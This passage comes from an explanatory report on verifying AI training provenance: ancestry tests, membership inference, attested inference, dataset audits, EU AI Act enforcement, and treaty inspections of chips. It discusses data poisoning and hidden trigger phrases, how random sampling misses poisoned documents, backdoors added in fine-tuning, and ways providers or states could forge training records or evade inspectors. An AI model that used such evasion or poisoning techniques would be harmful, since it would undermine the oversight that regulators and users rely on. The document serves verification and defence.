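The kit's first stage may link unrelated models, because it treats two models with identical architecture specifications as related without examining their weights, and two developers can train the same design independently. The kit did correctly separate Llama 2 from open_llama, an independent reproduction. It can also search a database for a model's likely ancestors, but the database covers only about 150 base models, while Hugging Face hosts more than two million models.

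Two models can share training data without descending from the same weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes two models trained on the same dataset with different starting weights and data orders, which its test correctly classified as independent. A test of this kind can therefore detect copied weights but not a shared source of poisoned text.

If the weights are not available, a Verifier can compare outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same next token for the same prompts, then checks whether they agree significantly more often than unrelated control models do. The choice of controls matters because models trained on similar data tend to give similar answers. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that such models can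 resemble each other more than a model resembles its descendant.

Kuditipudi and colleagues use the order of the training data instead. Like Choi and colleagues' tests on checkpoints, their method relies on the fact that language models remember recent training text better than older text:

1. The original developer picks a random sample of its training texts and notes when the model saw each one.
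2. It measures how probable the suspect model considers each text.
3. It calculates whether the suspect model favours the texts that came later in the original run.

If the developer shuffled the data, an unrelated model would favour the later texts only by chance, so the developer can calculate the exact probability of such a model producing a given result. Among more than 40 models fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo models, this probability was at most about 1 in 100 million for all but six. Some of those six had lost much of their quality during fine-tuning.

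The test also found an apparent error in the documentation of a widely used research model. EleutherAI describes pythia-2.8b-deduped as trained on a version of its dataset without duplicates. But the model's memory matched the order of the version with duplicates, and the odds of such a match by chance were about 1 in 10^60. Outsiders could discover this only because EleutherAI had published both datasets in their training order. Most developers do not publish this order, although Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose just part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

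An ancestry test can identify the parent model, but the Verifier then needs evidence about the parent. If the parent has no certificate, its training data remains unknown.

### Data that nobody may read

When the training data is private, outsiders have at most its hash. Huynh and Hardouin suggest that a trusted third party, such as a regulator, could examine the data and sign a report, but they doubt that one auditor would be as thorough as a community of outside reviewers. Proofs of exclusion can rule out only exact copies of particular files.

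Many models have no certificate or training record. For these, a Verifier can try membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to estimate whether a particular text was in its training data. Most methods look for text that the model predicts unusually well. Researchers often report the result as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a random text from the training data scores higher than a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

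In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested one of the strongest attacks, which compares the target model with reference models trained on different random subsets of the data, some containing the text in question and some not. They used 128 reference models for each target. When each target saw its data once, as is common for language models, the AUC stayed below 0.7, and it was 0.553 for the largest target, which had about a billion parameters. For a smaller model, the AUC was 0.620 when the model saw all the data once and 0.744 when it saw half as much data twice, so repeated text is easier to detect.

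Training 128 reference models is infeasible for a large model. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods that are more practical on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It matched texts from inside and outside the training data by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. The best methods reached an average AUC of 0.68. One of them, Zlib, compares how predictable a text is to the model with how well an ordinary compression program shrinks it. Its AUC was only 0.59 for pretraining text. Curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other data.

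To turn these figures into approximate error rates, assume that the scores for both groups of texts follow bell curves of equal width:

| Test | AUC | Texts misclassified at the best cutoff | Training texts found if 5% of other texts raise a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes and colleagues, 85 million parameters (their best result for data seen once) | 0.699 | 36% | 18% |
| Hayes and colleagues, about 1 billion parameters | 0.553 | 46% | 7% |
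| Shi and colleagues, Zlib on all data | 0.68 | 37% | 16% |
| Shi and colleagues, Zlib on pretraining text | 0.59 | 44% | 9% |

Some older studies reported much better results, but they often compared old text from the training data with newer text from outside it. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) explains that the methods had detected the difference in dates. When both groups came from the same source, the methods did no better than chance. Testing a whole dataset can strengthen the evidence by combining weak signals from many documents, but a difference between the two groups can still skew the result.

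Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, object to using any such method as proof. A court would want to know how often the test wrongly indicates that a developer used the text. To measure this, an expert would have to train the same model many times without the text, which requires the full training data and would be far too expensive even with it. Measuring the error rate on other texts doesn't solve the problem, since the disputed text may be unusually predictable even for a model that was never trained on it.

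Zhang and colleagues recommend stronger evidence for an owner who prepares in advance. A news publisher, for example, could add a random nine-digit number to each article. If a model later finds the real number more predictable than nearly all the alternatives, it probably trained on the article. The chance that an unrelated model ranks the real number among the top *k* is at most

*k / 1,000,000,000*

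For the top thousand, that is one in a million. A hidden watermark in the text can serve the same purpose, and so can getting the model to reproduce a long passage. These methods can show that a model was trained on certain data, but not that it wasn't. To prove that it left out pirated books, a developer still needs a reliable record of its training data.

### The model behind the service

Most people use AI models through a website or an app and never receive the weights. Aguirre and Millet point out that a dishonest provider could have one model certified and then deploy another, and users would have no way to tell.

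A trusted execution environment (TEE) can close this gap. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, in *Attestable Audits*, propose running safety tests inside a TEE and letting users verify that they are dealing with the model that passed. The provider and the auditor don't have to trust each other with the weights or the test questions. They built a prototype and tried it with Llama 3.1. In outline, a service with this kind of attested inference could work as follows:

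1. The auditor's tests run inside a TEE, which signs the results together with the hash of the weights.
2. The provider runs its service inside another TEE, where the software hashes the weights as it loads them.
3. When a user connects, the server sends an attestation with this hash, the identity of the serving software and the key for the encrypted connection.
4. The user's software compares the hash with those in the audit report and the training certificate. It sends the user's question only if they match.

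The attestation has to cover everything else that shapes the answers, including the system prompt and any adapters or filters. A provider that serves a quantized copy needs a record linking the copy to the certified original. Attested inference also has the weaknesses of other hardware certificates, especially when the provider owns the server.

Kuditipudi and colleagues' ancestry test could show that a service uses a descendant of the certified model, but not that it uses the certified model itself. The test still works after fine-tuning, so a version with a newly added backdoor could also pass.

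### Searching the data instead of the weights

Huynh and Hardouin accept that binding does not make a model safe. They argue that it reduces the problem to checking the code and data, and that the model should behave properly if both are clean. They set aside the possibility that a model learns unwanted behaviour from good data. Subliminal learning is another exception, because data can look clean when it isn't. Their argument still holds for many practical questions, such as whether a model was trained on a particular book, because anyone with the dataset can search for the book but nobody can see which book a weight came from.

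The amount of text is the main difficulty. The first stage of Olmo 3's training used 5.5 trillion tokens. Suppose that a document has 1,000 tokens on average and that a person reads 300 tokens a minute for 2,000 hours a year. An auditor would then have these options:

| Method | Work required | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| People read everything | About 150,000 years of full-time work | Anything a reader would recognise |
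| People read 10,000 random documents | About three months for one person | Problems that affect much of the data |
| A model with 1 billion parameters reads everything | About 10,000 GPU-hours, or $20,000 at $2 per hour | Whatever its developers trained it to recognise |
| A program searches for exact passages | Building one index of the text, after which searches are fast | Known passages, names and trigger phrases |

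The cost estimate for the third method assumes that the small model uses GPUs as efficiently as Olmo 3's training did. Automatic screening is affordable at about 1% of the cost of that training, but false alarms limit its value. If the screening model wrongly flagged one document in a thousand, people would have to review 5.5 million documents, or about 150 years of work. A higher threshold for flagging would reduce the false alarms but might let the poisoned documents through.

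Random sampling is even less useful for finding rare poisoned documents. If the dataset contained 250 of them, a sample of 10,000 documents would have about a 1 in 2,200 chance of including one. Nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough to poison a model trained on this much text, but an attacker could use ten times as many and the sample would probably still miss them all.

Exact search works well when the auditor knows what to look for. Shi and colleagues indexed the full training data of the OLMo 2 models to check whether a given sequence of 13 tokens appeared in it. Kuditipudi and colleagues' index of text used to train Pythia models took up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A publisher could use such an index to find its books, and a regulator could use it to find leaked test questions, but neither could use it to find an unknown trigger.

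Auditing is more realistic for fine-tuning data. The PAL\*M tests used about 52,000 instructions and responses, which one person could read in about five months at a minute each. Reviewers can also share the work on public datasets. If several developers train on the same files, one careful review applies to all their models, and each certificate shows whether the developer used the reviewed version.

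The link also makes an incident easier to investigate. Suppose a certified model starts misbehaving in response to a particular phrase. Investigators can search the dataset for the phrase, find out which source supplied the documents containing it, and warn other developers who used the same files. Without a reliable link, the developer could hand over a different dataset, so failing to find the phrase would not show that it was absent from the training data.

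Copyright disputes would change in a similar way. A developer that trained on pirated books could still describe its dataset as fully licensed, but the certificate would contain the hash of the data it actually used. If a court later ordered the developer to produce that data, it could not pass off a copy with the books removed, because the copy's hash would not match the certificate.

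## How regulators and treaty inspectors could use these checks

Current law mostly requires developers to describe their training data, not to prove the description is true. A regulator who doubts a description can demand more information. If the model is already finished, retraining selected segments is usually the only affordable way to test the developer's answer. A treaty inspector has a harder task, because the other state may also have trained a model it never declared.

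### What the law requires now

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training content. The documentation covers where the data came from, how the provider selected it and how much computing power training took. In the less detailed summary, which follows a Commission template, the provider lists the main datasets and the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content collected. The provider does not have to list individual works, such as books.

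Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they pose a systemic risk, but they are not exempt from the summary. The Act presumes such a risk above 10^25 training operations. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that the Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of 10^23 operations for classifying a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose.

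None of these duties requires a training certificate or a repeatable run. Ansari finds that the EU, the UK and the United States have relied on developers' self-reported compute figures, and that none has set up an independent technical way to check them.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can request the documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. If that is not enough, it can evaluate the model itself, appoint independent experts and request access to the source code. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also impose these fines for incorrect or misleading answers, but it first has to discover that the answers are incorrect or misleading. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

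Some US states are turning to audits, including Illinois in SB 315. An audit adds little evidence that a model's weights came from the stated data and code if the auditor sees only records that the developer wrote. Ansari describes a proposed four-level scale of assurance for AI audits. The highest level includes short-notice inspections, hardware attestation and destructive testing of sample hardware, and the scale's designers say this level is not yet feasible.

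### A regulator doubts a summary

Suppose that a developer has released a model about the size of Olmo 3, and that its summary says it licensed all its books. A former employee tells the regulator that the developer also used a pirated collection, equal to 4.5% of the training text. The regulator could turn to any of the methods described so far:

| Method | What the regulator could demand | What it would learn | What the developer would reveal |
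|---|---|---|---|
| Signed record | Signed hashes of the weights, code and data | Which files the developer vouches for | Only the hashes |
| Full retraining | Everything needed to repeat the run | Whether the declared data produces the released weights, if the run repeats exactly | All the data, code and settings |
| Segment retraining | The checkpoints, and the data for chosen segments | Whether training on the declared data explains those segments | The code, some checkpoints and some data |
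| Hardware certificate | The certificate issued during training | The hash of the data that the training program read | Only hashes, until someone has to search the data |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A proof that connects the committed data to the weights | That this data led to the weights, and whether it includes a particular file | The architecture, training algorithm and settings |

The regulator should demand the hashes immediately, to give the developer less time to prepare a false record. The regulator can then ask for the dataset and search it for the pirated books. If the books are there, the summary was false and no further test is needed. The developer might refuse to hand over the dataset, since the Act mentions access to source code but not to the complete training data. The regulator could reply that it cannot assess a summary without seeing the data.

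If the search finds nothing, the regulator still has to establish whether the developer used the data that was searched. Billing records from the cloud provider, which Ansari rates as available today, would not settle this, because the pirated books would add less than 5% to the computation, much less than crashes and other problems added for Olmo 3.

The developer cannot produce a hardware certificate for a run that is already over, and a zero-knowledge proof would cost far too much. Retraining the full run would cost about $2.75 million, and retraining one of 18 equal segments would cost about $150,000. If the developer had shuffled the pirated books through all its data, every segment would contain some, so retraining even one could expose them, as in Choi and colleagues' tests on small models. If the developer used the books in just one segment, retraining a few segments chosen at random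 would probably miss it. The regulator would do better to ask the former employee when the developer used the books.

The developer may say that it has deleted its checkpoints. The Act's documentation duty does not clearly require it to keep them, so the regulator could have only the employee's word. Requiring developers to hash their data before training and keep their checkpoints for several years would help more in later cases than a larger fine. For a company with a turnover of $1 billion, the maximum fine is about $30 million. If lying saves the company $10 million in licence fees, that fine deters it only if the chance of exposure is above one in three.

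Gomes proposes that training runs above a certain size should produce a signed record of the metered computation and the hardware used. This record would help a regulator check a declaration about compute, but it would help with the pirated books only if it also contained a hash of the data.

### Checking data that the developer keeps secret

An isolated cluster, as Choi and colleagues suggest, would let a developer keep its data secret during segment retraining. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, sets out how such a "trusted cluster" would work:

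1. The Prover gives the Verifier hashes of its data, settings and checkpoints.
2. The Verifier chooses which segments to check.
3. The Prover loads the files into the cluster, which has no outside connection and no permanent storage. The cluster confirms that they match the hashes.
4. The cluster retrains the segments and compares the results with the Prover's checkpoints. It can also run agreed tests on the data and the final weights.
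5. The Verifier learns only whether the Prover passed. A failure leads to an investigation.

The Prover fears that its files will leak, and the Verifier fears that someone will tamper with the test. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides control of the cluster between them. The Verifier supplies and guards the machines. The Prover controls everything that leaves the building, searches staff for storage devices and supervises them while they work. The Prover might also need to shield the room against radio signals.

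The Verifier may want to keep some of its tests secret so that the Prover cannot prepare for them. The Prover can accept this if the cluster's output is tiny, because a single "pass" or "fail" contains too little information to leak a model. Human auditors could follow up surprising results in a way that a fixed list of tests does not allow, but they would have to see intermediate results and might remember them. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might eventually do this work, since operators could wipe the AI's memory afterwards.

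Shavit suggests building one cluster for each type of AI chip, so that the hardware matches the Prover's. A state that suspects a hidden flaw in the other side's chips would not want to rely on them for the check. It could simulate them on hardware it trusts, but an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that this would cost around 10,000 times as much as running the real chip.

### Finding runs that nobody declared

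A regulator usually starts with a released model, but treaty inspectors also have to look for models that were never declared. Under a treaty that limits large training runs, a state could declare ten runs honestly and hide an eleventh. Binding the ten declared models to their data would not reveal the hidden one, so inspectors also need evidence of what the state's chips not used for the declared runs were doing.

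Shavit proposes having the chips record this evidence. A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip holds a piece of the weights, called a shard. At random moments, the chip's firmware would pause computation, copy the shard to storage and record its hash. The timing has to be random because a state that knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each copy. Inspectors would later visit a random sample of chips or have them brought to a neutral site. They would check each chip's serial number, read its recorded hashes and look for signs of tampering.

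The inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in the secret run. The number of inspections that gives them a probability *p* of doing so is

*n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − u × q)*

where *u* is the share of the state's chips used in the run and *q* is the probability that one of those chips has saved a snapshot by the time inspectors examine it. Each inspection misses with probability 1 − *u* × *q*, and the formula finds how many are needed before the chance that all of them miss falls to 1 − *p*.

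Suppose that a state owns 100,000 NVIDIA H100s and secretly uses 314 of them for a year, enough for about 10^25 operations at full speed. Each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, so about 95% have one after 30 days. A single inspection then has about a 0.3% chance of success, and inspectors need 771 over the year for a 90% chance of catching the run. Shavit gives these figures for runs of different sizes:

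| Operations in the run | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 2.56 × 10^24 (PaLM) | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

Larger runs take more compute to repeat but are easier to find, because they occupy more chips for longer. A state that uses fewer chips for longer reduces the probability of detection by less than 5%, because inspectors get more chances to sample each chip. Spreading the run over more chips makes detection more likely. The calculation counts only snapshots taken after a run has passed the permitted limit, so the guarantee applies to runs of at least twice that limit.

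Shavit assumes the world has ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Finding a training run of about 10^25 operations would then take some 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors; the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. The world probably has more than ten million chips by now, since Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly four million data-centre GPUs in 2023 alone. The number of inspections needed to find a run of the same size rises in proportion to the number of chips.

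The plan also needs a reliable register of who owns each chip, which governments could build by tracking chips from the factory. Chips sold before the scheme began may lack the necessary security features. The chips used for training also run climate models and other scientific programs, which their firmware cannot easily distinguish from training. Until someone solves this, Shavit would exempt some chips, and a state could try to hide a training run on those.

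### From a snapshot to a training record

A hash from one chip does not by itself identify the training data or the rest of the model. The state has to supply the training transcript that led to each snapshot, and the two sides check segments of that transcript on the trusted cluster. The snapshot makes forgery harder because the state cannot replace it later, so a false transcript has to lead to weights that contain exactly the recorded shard.

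Shavit also wants the firmware to record a hash of the state's data and settings before training, which commits the state to them. The state does not yet know which weights the chip will capture, so it cannot design a false record to match them. Like Choi and colleagues' seed, this commitment does not work for reinforcement learning.

A government can spend more on a forgery than a company would, and it can also write dishonest training code. Code that looks like a training program could simply copy prepared weights out of a file labelled as data. A Verifier who reran it would get the expected checkpoint every time. Baker and colleagues therefore propose constraints on the code as well as the data:

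| What a dishonest state might do | Possible countermeasure |
|---|---|
| Submit code that copies in finished weights | Accept only code with the structure of ordinary training, which computes each change to the weights from the data |
| Submit code that switches to another model for certain inputs | Require the intermediate results inside the model to match too |
| Spend months of computing time on a false transcript | Account for the state's chips, so that little capacity is left for forgery |
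| Add useless calculations to a declared run on paper, then use that time for a secret one | Search the code for calculations that do not affect the result |

The last countermeasure looks particularly difficult. An inspector might notice a calculation whose result the program throws away, but a skilled programmer can make such a calculation look useful. Nobody has shown that the constraints together rule out every forgery, and Baker and colleagues call for more attempts to break them.

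They do not rely on retraining alone. They describe six "layers" of verification, each of which should eventually be able to detect a violation independently:

- security features inside the AI chips
- devices that record data passing between chips or servers
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals, combined with segment retraining
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
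- national intelligence

The last three depend on people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, and anyone involved in a secret project might reveal it. A government could use a smaller, closely watched team, and automation may reduce the number of people it needs.

### How ready the methods are

Baker and colleagues conclude from published research and 18 expert interviews that whistleblower programmes and interviews need relatively little preparation. They expect states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Researchers still need, among other things, tests for deceptive code, trusted clusters, tamper-proof enclosures and a way to estimate how much power an honest run should use. In early 2025, they were doing little or no work on most of these problems. The grants the paper mentions are small, at $4.1 million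 in 2024 for one family of hardware designs and an expected $2 million to $10 million announced the following year.

Ansari also rates proofs of training as technically plausible but without working prototypes. That is fair for the largest runs but harsh on small-scale work, since Choi and colleagues have tested their procedure on real models. Inspectors can already visit data centres, which requires no new technology. Ansari estimates that the hardware a treaty would need most will take six to eight years or more, based on an earlier forecast of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for the new chips to spread.

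This schedule matters because a few companies currently make nearly all advanced chips, which makes it practical for governments to require new features. Ansari suggests that this leverage could weaken by about 2032, or 2036 in a more optimistic case. These dates are rough judgements, but they leave little slack in the schedule.

### Should the law demand proof?

Supporters of mandatory checks argue that a rule is hard to enforce if nobody can test whether a developer's statement is true. Aguirre and Millet make this argument about documentation under the EU AI Act, and Baker and colleagues make it about treaties, where a state may refuse to limit itself if its rival could cheat undetected. The argument is stronger for treaties, because a domestic regulator can also use search warrants, witnesses and lawsuits, and the threat of these already discourages some lies.

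One objection is that these checks require retraining and make developers store checkpoints that may each take up terabytes. Shavit accepts that a 1% overhead would be much easier to impose than 20%, and cites arms control research which suggests that very strict verification can make states less willing to comply. The proposed solution is to start with tests that need little compute and retrain only when one of them raises doubts. This makes sense for catching large omissions, but it could miss small amounts of undeclared data.

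The trusted cluster only partly protects trade secrets. Ansari regards perfect privacy and perfect verification as fundamentally in conflict. The cluster reduces this conflict by limiting what information leaves the room, but an inspector who receives only "fail" cannot tell a technical fault from a deliberate lie, and an investigation would have to reveal more. Developers would also have to trust the guards. They already take a similar risk with their own data-centre staff, but not with people working for a rival government.

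Ansari also warns that laws requiring immature technology would be unenforceable and would damage the regulator's credibility, and says governments should fund the research first. Gomes replies that hardware checks are useful if they make cheating harder than it is now, even if some people get around them, and that new chips could carry the required features while older ones are phased out. Gomes's argument is reasonable for recording large training runs but weaker for treating a certificate as conclusive in court, because researchers have already forged attestations on machines they controlled.

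A general duty could hurt small and open developers most. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, points out that few countries can train advanced models, so many depend on open weights, which they can download and adapt. Expensive checks could push these users towards unsupervised providers. A size threshold would spare them, and Shavit's scheme likewise does not cover small-scale training. But some dangerous changes are too small for any threshold based on computing power to catch. Gomes cites an experiment in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to compromise a model's safety training.

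Requiring hardware certificates would also make every country depend on the few companies that design and manufacture AI chips, chiefly NVIDIA and TSMC. States that import chips may fear that a checking system could be used to switch their machines off. Gomes's proposal would restrict chips whose owners miss a regular compliance check. To share control, Gomes suggests that regional authorities under bodies such as the African Union or Mercosur verify certificates and settle disputes.

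Baker and colleagues propose a technical alternative in the form of separate monitoring devices whose open design both sides can inspect. A device placed between servers could work with many existing machines, but it could keep only a sample of the traffic, because data arriving at 100 gigabytes per second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. It would also miss the traffic inside each server. To record that, engineers would have to modify proprietary connections such as NVIDIA's NVLink, which would again require NVIDIA's cooperation.
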